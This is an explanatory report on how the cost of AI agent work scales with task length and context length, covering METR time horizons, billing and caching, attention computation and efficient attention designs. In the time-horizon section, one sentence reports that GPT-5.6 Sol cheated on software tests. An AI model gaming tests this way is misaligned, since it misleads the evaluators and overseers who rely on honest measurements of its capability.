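# How the cost of frontier AI tasks changes with task length and context length

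## What it means for a longer task to cost more

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in many steps, opening files, running code, checking the result and trying again. The length of the tasks that agents can complete has grown quickly. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, could do programming work that takes a person about 30 seconds. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, could do work that takes a person about 12 hours. Both figures are rough estimates by METR, a research group that tests AI models. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

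A longer task costs more in total because the agent does more work. The open question is whether an AI's cost for each hour's worth of human work rises, falls, or stays the same as tasks get longer. A freelance programmer charges about the same for the tenth hour as for the first, so the total price rises roughly in proportion to the task's length. If an agent's total cost grows faster than that, a person becomes cheaper at some task length, however little the agent costs on short tasks.

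### Tokens, calls and the agent loop

Models read and write text in tokens, which are often only part of a word, and providers, the companies that run the models, bill by the token. The context is everything the model takes into account when it produces the next token: its instructions, the user's request, any documents, and what the model has already written. A call is one request to the model, in which a context goes in and new tokens come out.

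No memory of the conversation carries over from one model call to the next, so an agent has to resend the history each time. Anthropic's developer guide *Prompt caching* gives the example of a user asking about the weather in Paris. The first call contains the question, and the model outputs a request to use a weather tool. The agent's program runs the tool, then makes a second call containing the question, the model's earlier output and the tool's result, which together let the model answer. An agent fixing a bug repeats this loop dozens or hundreds of times, with source files and test results in place of the weather report, and its context gets longer every time.

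Each call has two stages. During prefill, the provider's chips process the input in parallel, and at each layer of the model they compute two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. The model uses a token's key to determine how relevant that token is to later ones, and its value to pass information to them. During decode, the chips produce the output one token at a time, and every new token needs the keys and values of the tokens before it. The chips keep these in memory, in the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them for each new token. With full attention, the standard design, the model compares each token with every earlier one, so each further token takes more computation as the context grows.

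A provider can also keep the KV cache after a call ends. If the next call starts with exactly the same tokens, as it does when an agent only adds to the end of its history, the chips can reuse the stored keys and values and run prefill on only the new tokens. Anthropic keeps a cache for five minutes by default, and each use restarts the five minutes at no extra charge. An agent that waits ten minutes for a test suite to finish will lose the cache unless the developer has paid for the one-hour version.

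### What the customer pays for

A bill for an agent's work therefore has four kinds of charge. Fresh input is text that the provider processes without storing. Cache writes are new text that the provider processes and stores. Cache reads are stored input that the provider reuses at a discount, and output is what the model writes, including its reasoning. The table applies Anthropic's November 2026 prices for Claude Opus 5.5 to a hypothetical mid-task call with a context of 100,000 tokens.

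| Entry | Price per million tokens | Tokens in the call | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | $4.00 | 0 | $0.000 |
| Cache write (5 minutes) | $5.00 | 2,000 | $0.010 |
| Cache read | $0.20 | 98,000 | $0.020 |
| Output | $20.00 | 1,000 | $0.020 |

The call costs about 5 cents. With no cache, the whole context would count as fresh input and the same call would cost 42 cents. A token the model writes can be billed many times, first as output, then as a cache write in the next call, and then as a cache read in every later call.

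These prices need not track what the provider spends on computation. Anthropic charges 10% of the input price for a cache read on most of its models, 5% on Opus 5.5 and 2.5% on Claude Fable 5.1, a larger model. The small Claude Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much per token once a prompt passes 100,000 tokens, whereas Opus 5.5's prices don't change with length. The computation needed to process a prompt does not jump fivefold at that threshold, but a customer whose agent crosses it on Haiku still pays much more for long tasks.

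The third amount is the expected cost per success, which matters to anyone who needs the job done. An agent that costs $10 per attempt and succeeds half the time costs an average of $20 per correct result, if the customer can recognise a correct result and try again after a failure. A longer task can affect the provider's spending, the customer's bill and the cost per success differently. For example, a provider may absorb a rise in its own costs for a while, and the price per attempt may stay the same while the success rate falls.

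### Task length and time horizon

This report measures work in human time to compare the cost of long and short tasks per unit of work. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it, not how long the AI runs. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to do each task as fast as they can. The task length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. These people start with about as much context as a new hire, so someone who already knew the code would often be faster.

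METR then has an AI agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve to the results. In symbols, the predicted chance of success on a task of length L is

p(L) = 1 / (1 + (L/H)^β),

where β sets how steeply success falls off with length. At L = H the chance is exactly one half, and H is the model's 50% time horizon. An 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve passes through 80%. Since both are lengths of human work, a 12-hour horizon does not mean that the agent runs for 12 hours; METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Nor does the horizon mark a clean edge. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

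Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had one between 11.3 and over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this test set because only five of its 228 tasks are that long. In November 2026, METR released an update with tasks that it estimates would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

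METR's definition also requires a single task to be a coherent piece of work that can't be trivially split into independent parts. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems are therefore a one-hour task done a thousand times. Together they cost a thousand times as much as one problem, but the unit cost is constant only because the problems are independent. Debugging a complex system is different, because each fix exposes new faults that an agent can understand only if it remembers what has already failed.

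### Cost per human-hour and the cost exponent

The cost per human-hour is the cost of the AI's work divided by the task length in hours. An agent that spends $30 on a task that takes a human six hours costs $5 per human-hour, no matter how long the agent runs.

A convenient way to describe how this changes with length is a power law:

C(L) = a · L^b

If a task that takes a human L hours costs C = a · L^b, then a is the cost of a one-hour task and b is the cost exponent. The cost per human-hour is C/L = a · L^(b−1), which is constant if b = 1, rises with length if b > 1 and falls if b < 1. Two tasks of different lengths give a crude estimate of b, using b = log(C₂/C₁) / log(L₂/L₁). For example, if a task four times as long costs eight times as much, then b = log 8 / log 4 = 1.5, and the longer task costs twice as much per human-hour.

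Small differences in b matter a lot when task lengths vary widely. If a one-hour task costs an agent $2 and a person charges $100 an hour, the agent stops being cheaper at the length L, in hours, where 2 · L^b = 100 · L. That length is 2,500 hours with b = 1.5, which is more than a working year, and 50 hours with b = 2. With b = 1 or less, the agent remains cheaper for all tasks longer than an hour.

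Real costs will not follow a power law exactly. Every task has some fixed overhead, such as the instructions and tool descriptions that the agent has to send even for a small job. If an agent costs $1 to set up and $1 for each human-hour of work, the exponent between one and four hours is only 0.66, because longer tasks spread the set-up cost over more work. Between 16 and 64 hours it is 0.97. An exponent measured on short tasks can therefore predict the cost of long ones poorly, even if the cost of each hour of work stays the same.

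The task lengths are another source of error, especially for the longest tasks. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in its suite that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. If an agent spends sixteen times as much on a task labelled 16 hours as on a one-hour task, the exponent b is 1. But if a skilled person would need only 8 hours for the longer task, the true exponent is 1.33. Overestimating the lengths of the longest tasks would therefore hide a rise in unit cost, while underestimating them would make unit cost appear to rise when it doesn't.

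Disagreement about whose time to count affects the exponent b less. The commentator Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that at an 80% success rate AI models handle real tasks of about nine minutes inside Google and, after his own adjustment, 16 minutes inside OpenAI. METR's 80% horizon for Mythos Preview is about four hours. Part of the gap arises because the real tasks are messier, and part because METR times a generally skilled programmer, while a specialist may be up to ten times faster. If specialists were ten times faster at every task length, each cost per human-hour would be ten times higher, but b would stay the same. It would change only if the specialist's speed advantage varied with task length.

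### Four comparisons that people run together

"Do longer tasks cost more?" can mean at least four things. The simplest is whether one model, with its settings unchanged, costs more to run on longer tasks than on shorter ones. This comparison isolates the effect of length, but failures can still distort it, because an agent that gives up early on hard tasks will look cheap on them.

Another version keeps the model but raises the budget, so that the model can reason for longer or make more attempts and succeed at tasks it would otherwise fail. Time horizons are of little use here, because METR's original study set token limits high enough that success rates had levelled off. METR measures this separately with the expenditure horizon, the budget at which spending on an agent and spending on a person yield equal improvement. As The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains, agents tend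 to give more improvement for the money below that budget, and people above it. This pattern concerns extra spending on one problem, so it would not by itself show that a four-hour task costs more per hour than a one-hour task.

One can also take the best model of each year and measure its cost on tasks at its own time horizon. Charts of AI progress lend themselves to this comparison, which changes the model and the task together. Alternatively, one can track the cost of a single task over the years. In a note on ways of measuring agents, METR quotes a distinction that Gundlach and colleagues draw between these two: a fixed level of capability becomes dramatically cheaper over time, while performance at the frontier keeps requiring higher spending.

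How far the cost of a fixed task falls depends on token use as well as list price. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Fable 5.1 cost $10 and $50. If cache prices fell in proportion, a task that used the same number of each kind of token would cost 20% less on Fable 5.2, but the saving would disappear if Fable 5.2 needed 25% more tokens of every kind.

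This example uses invented numbers to show how far the four answers can differ. Model A, the best of its year, has a time horizon of one hour. Model B comes out a year later and has a time horizon of four hours. All amounts are per attempt.

| What changes | Amounts spent | Cost per human-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Task length, for model B at fixed settings | $2 for one hour, $16 for four hours | Doubles, from $2 to $4 |
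| Budget, for model A until it succeeds at four-hour tasks half the time | $4 for one hour, $64 for four hours | Quadruples, from $4 to $16 |
| The best model, each at its own horizon | A: $4 for one hour; B: $16 for four hours | Stays at $4 |
| The year, for one fixed one-hour task | A: $4; B: $2 | Halves, from $4 to $2 |

Moving from model A on a one-hour task to model B on a four-hour task combines two changes that cancel out. Switching models on the one-hour task halves the unit cost, and lengthening the task on model B doubles it. Cost at the frontier can therefore stay flat even when the cost exponent is steep, as long as new models cut the price of old tasks fast enough to offset it.

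Counting failures again changes how much the cost rises. Suppose that B succeeds at 90% of one-hour tasks and, as its time horizon implies, 50% of four-hour tasks. Its expected cost per success then rises by a factor of 3.6, from $2.22 to $8 per human-hour, while its cost per attempt only doubles, from $2 to $4 per human-hour.

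## Why long contexts take more computation and memory

An agent's context grows as it works, so long tasks tend to have long contexts. Longer contexts raise the provider's costs in two ways. The chips do more arithmetic per token, because the model compares each token with everything before it. They also move more data, because the model reads the KV cache for every token it writes, and the cache grows with the context. Both effects are small in contexts of a few thousand tokens.

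### How full attention works

A model processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers for every token, and attention is the step that passes information from one token's list to another's. Suppose a test log near the start of an agent's context names a faulty file, and 20,000 tokens later the model is about to write that file's name. Attention is how the model retrieves it. For the current token, a layer does the following:

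1. It multiplies the token's list of numbers by three sets of learned weights to get a query, a key and a value. The query encodes which kinds of earlier token would be useful here, and the key encodes what kind of token this one is.
2. It compares the query with the key of every earlier token, by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. A high score means that the earlier token is relevant.
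3. It divides the scores by a constant and converts them into positive weights that add up to 1, using a function called softmax.
4. It multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the results. The rest of the layer then works on this weighted sum.

If three earlier tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0 after the division, softmax gives them weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the first token's value dominates the sum. Each layer runs this procedure in many separate heads in parallel. Each head has its own learned parameters, and different heads can capture different relationships between tokens.

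Comparing keys and summing values both involve every earlier token, so this work grows in proportion to the token's context. Each token is also compared with itself, so the 10th token needs 10 comparisons and the 1,000th needs 1,000. A sequence of N tokens needs N(N+1)/2 comparisons in total, which is 500,500 for 1,000 tokens and 2,001,000 for 2,000. Doubling the length roughly quadruples the total, which is why people call full attention quadratic.

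The KV cache doesn't change this, because the chips still have to compare each new token with every stored key.

### The context length at which attention costs as much as the rest

Attention is only part of a model's work. Most of the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, act on each token separately, and that work is the same for the 10th token as for the 100,000th. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), an estimate of how many tokens the world's chips can produce, gives a formula for each part. For the parameters, also called weights, it is

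operations per token = 2 × N

where N is the number of active parameters, those that the model uses for any one token. Each of them takes part in one multiplication and one addition. For attention, the formula is

operations per token = 2 × (d_k + d_v) × n × h × l

where n is the number of tokens in the context, h the number of heads in each layer and l the number of layers. A key contains d_k numbers, which the layer uses in the comparison, and a value contains d_v numbers, which it uses in the weighted sum. Setting the two formulas equal and solving for n gives the break-even context, at which attention takes as many operations as everything else:

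n = N / ((d_k + d_v) × h × l)

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, applied its formulas to Kimi K2.6, a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI has published. K2.6 has a trillion parameters, but each token passes through only a small share of them. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6* page lists 32 billion active parameters, 61 layers and 64 heads. The company's technical report on the original model in the series, *Kimi K2* (2025), has the same numbers of layers and heads and gives the active parameters more exactly as 32.6 billion. For the sizes of keys and values, SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches AI hardware, cites Moonshot's configuration file for K2.7-Code, which shares K2.6's architecture. Each key has 128 numbers plus another 64 that encode the token's position, and each value has 128. Epoch leaves out the 64 position numbers for simplicity, which gives

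n = 32.6 billion / (256 × 64 × 61) ≈ 33,000 tokens.

With the position numbers included, the break-even falls to about 26,000 tokens. The table uses Epoch's simpler version, and all operations are in billions.

| Context in tokens | Attention, last token | Attention and weights, last token | Average per token over the whole prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 67 | 66 |
| 8,000 | 16 | 81 | 73 |
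| 25,000 | 50 | 115 | 90 |
| 128,000 | 256 | 321 | 193 |
| 256,000 | 512 | 577 | 321 |

Well below the break-even point, the average computation per token is nearly constant. Lengthening a prompt from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens raises the average by about a tenth, while lengthening it from 8,000 to 128,000 multiplies it by 2.6. The average rises more slowly than the computation for the last token because the model compares early tokens with few others. Attention takes half of the operations for the whole prompt only when the prompt reaches about 65,000 tokens.

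The same number of operations can take different amounts of time. Epoch assumes that the chips apply the weights in 4-bit arithmetic and compute attention in 8-bit arithmetic, which is more precise but slower. If the 8-bit operations run at half the speed, attention already takes as much time as applying the weights when the context is about 16,000 tokens long.

Moonshot has published a figure that allows a check on the formula. *Kimi K2* largely copies the architecture of DeepSeek-V3, another Chinese model, but has half as many heads. Moonshot calculated that going back to 128 heads would increase the operations by 83% at a context of 128,000 tokens. Doubling the heads doubles the work of attention, so the increase should roughly equal attention's share of the total. With the position numbers included, Epoch's formula puts that share at 83% for the last token of such a context. (This ignores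 the extra weights that the added heads would need.)

In Moonshot's smaller experiments, doubling the number of attention heads cut the model's error in predicting text by only 0.5% to 1.2%, and the company decided that this didn't justify the extra computation in a model meant to run agents. Doubling them would also have roughly halved the break-even context length. The 33,000-token figure therefore depends on the model's design, and a developer who expects long contexts can change it.

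### Why writing is limited by memory

Chips spend time moving data as well as doing arithmetic. They store the weights and the KV cache in their main memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and must move them to the circuits that do the arithmetic. Epoch takes the time for each stage of a call to be the arithmetic time or the data-movement time, whichever is longer. Its example uses a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, which can read 576 terabytes per second in total, and requests with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens.

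During prefill, the model processes all the input tokens together, so the rack reads the 500 gigabytes of weights only once, which takes about 0.9 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes about 1 millisecond for each request. When the rack handles more than a few requests at a time, data movement hardly matters, and computation determines how long prefill takes.

In decode, the model must generate each token before it can start on the next, so the rack reads the weights again at every step. For 1,000 output tokens, these reads take 868 milliseconds. Each read of the weights serves all the requests in progress, but the rack must read a separate KV cache for each request because each has its own history. Over the 1,000 tokens, each request adds about 0.5 milliseconds of cache reading and 0.3 milliseconds of arithmetic. Epoch therefore finds that memory traffic limits decode regardless of how many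 requests the rack serves.

The cache traffic grows with the context. Epoch's figure of 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens works out at 35 kilobytes per token, which is small because K2.6 stores its keys and values in compressed form. To write one token, the model reads the whole cache:

- 0.28 gigabytes at a context of 8,000 tokens
- 0.9 gigabytes at 25,000 tokens
- 4.5 gigabytes at 128,000 tokens

A 1,000-token answer at the longest of these contexts therefore requires reading about 4.5 terabytes. For long outputs, the total amount of cache read grows quadratically, as attention arithmetic does, because each new token lengthens the cache. A model that started from an almost empty context and wrote 128,000 tokens of reasoning would read about 290 terabytes of cache, which would take half a second at the whole rack's memory bandwidth.

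In speculative decoding, a small draft model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in a single pass, so each read from memory can produce more than one token. Epoch estimates that this triples decode speed but raises total output by a factor of only 1.6 to 2, because it doesn't speed up prefill. The amount of data read in each pass still grows in proportion to context length.

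K2.6's compression also adds computation. During decode, the model works directly on the compressed keys and values, because expanding them at every step would be wasteful. Each compressed version has 512 numbers, where an ordinary key or value has 128. Epoch calculates that this roughly quadruples the attention operations for each output token, or triples them once the position numbers are included. With the factor of four, the break-even context is about 8,000 tokens for an output token, compared with 33,000 for an input token. Epoch still finds that memory limits decode more than computation does, so the compression is worth the extra operations.

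### FlashAttention

Long prompts used to cause another kind of memory traffic, which providers can now mostly avoid. Standard implementations of attention wrote every score to HBM, read the scores back to apply softmax, then wrote the resulting weights to HBM and read them back. For a 128,000-token prompt, a full table of scores has about 16 billion entries for each head in each layer.

*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) introduced an algorithm of the same name that never writes this table to HBM. It uses the small, fast memory next to the arithmetic circuits. On Nvidia's A100 chip, this memory is about ten times as fast as HBM but holds only 192 kilobytes per processing unit. The algorithm splits the queries, keys and values into blocks that fit there and computes the scores one block at a time, adding each block's contribution to the result and then discarding its scores.

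Softmax is hard to compute block by block because turning any score into a weight requires the sum over all the scores. FlashAttention keeps a running maximum and a running sum for each query and rescales the partial result whenever a new block changes them. After the last block, the result is the same as in standard attention.

Dao and colleagues compared FlashAttention with the standard method on a medium-sized version of GPT-2, with 1,024 tokens of context. FlashAttention reduced memory traffic from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds, but increased the number of operations from 66.6 to 75.2 billion. The operations rose because the test included the backward pass, the part of training that works out how to adjust the weights, where FlashAttention recomputes scores that the standard method stores. A provider serving a finished model runs only the forward pass, where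 the number of operations is of the same order for both methods, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

FlashAttention therefore doesn't change the break-even context. It makes the memory that attention needs grow in proportion to the context length instead of its square, but *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, points out that memory traffic still grows quadratically, with a far smaller constant. Dao and colleagues also proved that no exact attention algorithm can improve on this growth for every size of fast memory. FlashAttention doesn't reduce cache reads during decode either, because the chips must still fetch every stored key and value from HBM for each new query.

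### How many tokens the world's chips can produce

Epoch used this model of prefill and decode to estimate what the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce if they all ran K2.6. Nvidia had sold about 3.4 million of these Blackwell-generation chips by the end of 2025. They made up around 40% of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch required at least 35 output tokens per second for each user. Its theoretical model overestimated real performance five-fold on average, so Epoch adjusted it to fit 111 benchmark runs that SemiAnalysis had published.

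The second column of the table has Epoch's results. The other two are arithmetic from them, counting input and output tokens together.

| Input tokens per 1,000 output tokens | Output tokens per second | All tokens processed per second | Chip time per token processed, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion | 1 |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 156 billion | 1.2 |
| 128,000 | 0.5 billion | 65 billion | 2.8 |

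Output falls 40-fold from the first row to the last, mostly because the requests in the last row have 16 times as much input to process. Per token processed, the cost rises only about 2.8-fold. Epoch's figures are heavily rounded, and if each is correct to one significant digit, the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.9 to 3.9. Counting operations alone gives a ratio of 2.6 for the average input token. The close agreement is partly luck, since Epoch's estimate also covers decode, memory traffic and the slower 8-bit arithmetic.

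Chip time per token also starts to rise near the calculated break-even point. A request with 25,000 input tokens needs 3.3 times the chip time of one with 8,000, which is close to proportional for 3.1 times the input. A request with 128,000 input tokens needs 12 times the chip time of one with 25,000, for 5.1 times the input.

These figures assume no cached input. Epoch models every request as a single turn, so the chips run prefill on all 128,000 tokens each time. That fits someone who pastes in a long document and asks one question, but an agent in the middle of a task usually adds a little to a history that the provider has already processed. Elsewhere in the same article, Epoch assumes that 80% of input comes from the cache when it converts software engineers' budgets into tokens.

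If 126,000 of the 128,000 tokens are in the cache, prefill on K2.6 takes about 39 times fewer operations. The saving is smaller than the 64-fold drop in new tokens because the new tokens come at the end, where each must be compared with the longest context. Decode takes as much work as before, since every output token still requires a read of the whole cache. For an agent with a working cache, the fall in output is therefore probably smaller than 40-fold, and memory traffic is more likely than arithmetic to be the limit.

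The totals are also out of date by now, because the capacity to run agents has been growing. Li estimates how fast in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, a later Epoch analysis. The ratios between the rows should stay accurate for longer, because Epoch projected almost the same growth rate for short and long contexts.

### Models whose design is secret

These calculations cannot be repeated for the leading closed models. Epoch notes that little is known about their architectures or how they differ from K2.6, and a break-even context cannot be calculated without the numbers of active parameters, heads and layers.

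The time that a model takes to respond offers some indirect evidence. In a later experiment, Epoch AI sent prompts of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with reasoning switched off, and measured the time until the first word came back. With prompts this long, most of that time should be prefill. Only about 2,000 tokens of each prompt came from a cache. Epoch fitted the curve

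t = α + βx + γx²

to the results, where t is the time in seconds and x is the length of the prompt in millions of tokens. If full attention makes up much of the work, γ should be clearly above zero.

On OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, each additional token added more time as the context grew. On Terra, another 10,000 tokens added 0.07 seconds at a context of 100,000 tokens and 0.22 seconds at a million. On Claude Sonnet 5, the time rose linearly, by about 0.13 seconds per 10,000 tokens. The results for Claude Opus 5 also fit a straight line, but they were too noisy to rule out a substantial curve.

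An additional token takes twice as long as one at the start of the prompt when x = β/2γ. This happens at about 345,000 tokens for Terra, 555,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 880,000 for Astra, all at least ten times K2.6's break-even of 33,000. The comparison is rough because β includes anything else that grows with the prompt, such as upload time. Even so, full attention seems to account for a much smaller share of the work in these models than in K2.6, and a still smaller share in Sonnet 5.

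OpenAI's prices reflect some of the extra computation and memory that long contexts take. The company doubles the input price of GPT-5.6 models for requests of more than 272,000 tokens, while Anthropic charges the same rate at any length for the Claude models that Epoch tested. Excluding a fixed delay of about 0.65 seconds per request, Terra's fitted time per input token is about twice as long for a 900,000-token prompt as for a 100,000-token one. This increase is similar in size to OpenAI's surcharge, but it happens gradually rather than at a single threshold.

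A model could break even at such a long context if it had more active parameters for each attention head or used full attention in fewer of its layers. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page lists full attention in only 24 of 93 layers for K3, the successor to K2.6. K3 also has 104 billion active parameters and 96 heads. If its keys and values are the same size as K2.6's, and the lighter attention in its other layers adds little computation, its break-even context is about 176,000 tokens.

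## Attention designs that avoid the full quadratic cost

Developers can reduce the resources attention uses in several ways. The table shows how each design's resource use grows over a sequence of N tokens.

| Design | What changes | Attention computation | KV cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped-query and latent attention | Each token takes up less of the cache | Grows with N² | Grows with N |
| Sliding window | Each token reads only the last W tokens | Grows with N | Stops growing at W tokens |
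| Sparse selection | Each token reads only k chosen tokens | Grows with N, plus a cheap scan that grows with N² | Grows with N |
| Compressed attention | One cache entry covers several tokens | Grows with N², but more slowly | Grows with N, but more slowly |
| Linear attention | A table of fixed size replaces the cache | Grows with N | Fixed size |

Most recent models combine two or more of these.

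### Smaller cache entries

In the original form of attention, every head has its own keys and values. A model with the dimensions of Kimi K2.6 (61 layers, 64 heads, and 128 numbers in each key and value) would then store about a megabyte per token, at one byte per number. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one key and one value. With eight key-value heads instead of 64, the same model would store 125 kilobytes per token.

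Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in its V2 model, stores one short list of numbers per token at each layer instead of all the keys and values. *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* (2026) describes this as projecting the keys and values into a smaller, latent form. K2.6 uses this design, and its cache takes 35 kilobytes per token.

Neither design skips any comparisons. Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, give the operations for one layer of grouped-query attention as

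2 × H_q × d_h × N²

where H_q is the number of query heads and d_h the size of each. The number of key-value heads doesn't appear, because sharing keys saves memory and leaves the arithmetic as it was.

### Sliding windows

With a sliding window, each token attends only to the most recent tokens, 128 of them in DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. Information can still travel further, because each of those tokens already carries information from its own window in the layer below. In a model with 40 layers and a window of 128, information could in theory travel about 5,000 tokens. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the model's technical report, cites earlier work showing that the effective reach is much shorter.

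An agent that needs a file name from a test log 20,000 tokens back can't rely on attention windows alone, so developers combine them with another form of attention that covers the whole context.

### Sparse selection

DeepSeek-V3.2 chooses which earlier tokens to read. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), each layer does the following for the current token:

1. A small component called the lightning indexer computes several short queries for the current token. Every earlier token already has one short indexer key.
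2. The indexer compares these queries with the key of every earlier token, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest using learned weights. This gives each earlier token one score.
3. The layer selects the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores.
4. It runs ordinary softmax attention on those tokens and ignores the others.

DeepSeek started from V3.1-Terminus, a finished model with full attention. It first trained only the indexer, for 1,000 steps, to predict how much attention the existing heads paid to each token. It then switched on the selection and trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens.

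At a context of 128,000 tokens, the main attention reads only 1.6% of them. The indexer still has to score every token to select those. Its total work therefore grows quadratically with prompt length, as in full attention, but each comparison takes much less compute.

The design of Lai and colleagues, which the Chinese company MiniMax uses in its M3 model, shows how much this matters. It selects blocks of 128 tokens instead of single tokens, and each token reads 16 blocks, or 2,048 tokens in all. The operations for one layer are

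H_kv × d_idx × N² + 4 × H_q × d_h × N × 2,048

where H_kv is the number of key-value heads and d_idx the size of the indexer's keys. The first term is the scan and the second is the attention to the selected blocks. If 16 query heads share each key-value head, and the indexer's keys are as long as the ordinary ones, full attention takes 32N / (N + 131,072) times as many operations.

| Context in tokens | Full attention's operations, relative to sparse | Scan's share of the sparse operations |
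|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 1.9 | 6% |
| 131,072 | 16 | 50% |
| 1,048,576 | 28.4 | 89% |

The last ratio matches the 28.4-fold saving that Lai and colleagues report at a million tokens. The saving can't exceed 32-fold at any context length, because the scan accounts for nearly all the work when the context is very long. The measured speedups at a million tokens on Nvidia's H800 chips were smaller, at 14.2-fold for prefill and 7.6-fold for decode.

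Sparse selection doesn't shrink the cache, because the model might select any earlier token at a later step. The chips still have to store all the tokens, though they read far fewer of them at each step.

Much recent work tries to reduce the computation the scan requires. In V3.2 every layer runs its own scan, and *IndexCache* (2026) proposes letting some layers reuse another layer's selection. *AttentionIndex* (2026) replaces the exhaustive scan with a faster approximate search and measures the share of the full scan's selected tokens that the search also finds.

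### Compressed attention in DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek's V4 models also reduce the number of entries to scan. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two kinds of layer, which mostly alternate.

In compressed sparse attention, the layer merges every four tokens into one cache entry, a weighted sum whose weights depend on the tokens' content. Neighbouring entries overlap, so each one draws on eight tokens. An indexer scores the entries, and the layer attends to the 512 highest-scoring ones in V4-Flash, or 1,024 in the larger V4-Pro. In heavily compressed attention, the layer merges every 128 tokens into one entry and attends to all the entries. Both kinds of layer also attend to the last 128 tokens uncompressed, which preserves recent detail.

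A million tokens become 250,000 entries in the first kind of layer and about 7,800 in the second. DeepSeek calculates that at this length, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's operations per token and 10% of its cache, even though V4-Pro has more active parameters. V4-Pro's cache is about 2% of the size that a common form of grouped-query attention would need.

Both kinds of layer remain quadratic. V4-Flash has 21 layers with an indexer and 20 with heavy compression, according to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026). With the dimensions DeepSeek has published, its operations for one token at a context of a million are roughly:

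- 86 billion for the indexers' scans
- 26 billion for applying the weights
- 20 billion for reading the heavily compressed entries
- 2 billion for attending to the selected entries and the recent tokens

The scan takes the most operations, but it runs in fast 4-bit arithmetic, so its share of the time is smaller than its share of the operations. Attention as a whole takes as many operations as the weights at a context of about 220,000 tokens, compared with 33,000 for K2.6.

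V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek released in September 2026, saves more by sharing work between layers. Only four of its 40 layers create new compressed entries and scan the whole context. Another four search a shortlist of at most 16,384 positions, 30 reuse an earlier layer's selection, and two use only a sliding window. Of the four layers that scan the whole context, three merge each pair of tokens into one entry and the fourth stores a separate entry for each token, so the model stores 2.5 entries per token. Each entry takes 356 bytes, which gives the 890 bytes per token that DeepSeek reports.

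| Model | Cache per token | Cache at a million tokens | Attention operations for the last token, in billions |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2.6's dimensions, separate keys and values for every head | 1 MB | 1,000 GB | 2,000 |
| K2.6's dimensions, eight key-value heads | 125 KB | 125 GB | 2,000 |
| K2.6 with latent attention | 35 KB | 35 GB | 2,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3.6 KB | 3.6 GB | 109 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.9 KB | 0.9 GB | 24 |

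The K2.6 rows use the prefill formula, extended to a million tokens for comparison. The two DeepSeek models also have fewer active parameters than K2.6, so not all of the difference comes from the attention design.

DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash's operations per output token rise by only a quarter when the context grows from 4,000 to a million tokens, counting each low-precision operation as less than a full one. For a model like this, the computation for each token costs little more at the end of a long task than at the start.

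DeepSeek also halved the compute needed for prefill, the processing of new input, at every context length. The upper 20 layers take their compressed keys and values from the output of layer 20, so most of the prompt doesn't pass through them.

### Linear attention and hybrids

Linear attention does away with the cache. Softmax forces a model to keep every key separately, because each weight depends on all the scores for the current query. If the layer uses the plain score q·k instead, it can rearrange the sum:

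Σ (q·kᵢ) vᵢ = q · (Σ kᵢvᵢᵀ)

The part in brackets doesn't involve the query, so the layer can build it up as tokens arrive. For each token it does three things:

1. It computes a query, a key and a value as usual.
2. It multiplies every number in the key by every number in the value, which gives a table of 128 × 128 numbers, and adds this to a running table.
3. It multiplies the query by the running table to get the output.

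The running table takes as much memory as the keys and values of 64 tokens, and its size and the work per token stay constant as the context grows. But the table blends all the tokens. If many of them have similar keys, a query returns a mixture of their values, and the model can't look up the original values. Practical versions add rules for fading or overwriting old contents.

Hybrid models keep full attention in some layers so they can still look up exact details. *MiniMax-01* (2025) describes a model that uses full softmax attention in every eighth layer and a form of linear attention in the rest. This cuts the quadratic part of the computation and the growing part of the cache to an eighth of what they would be with full attention in every layer.

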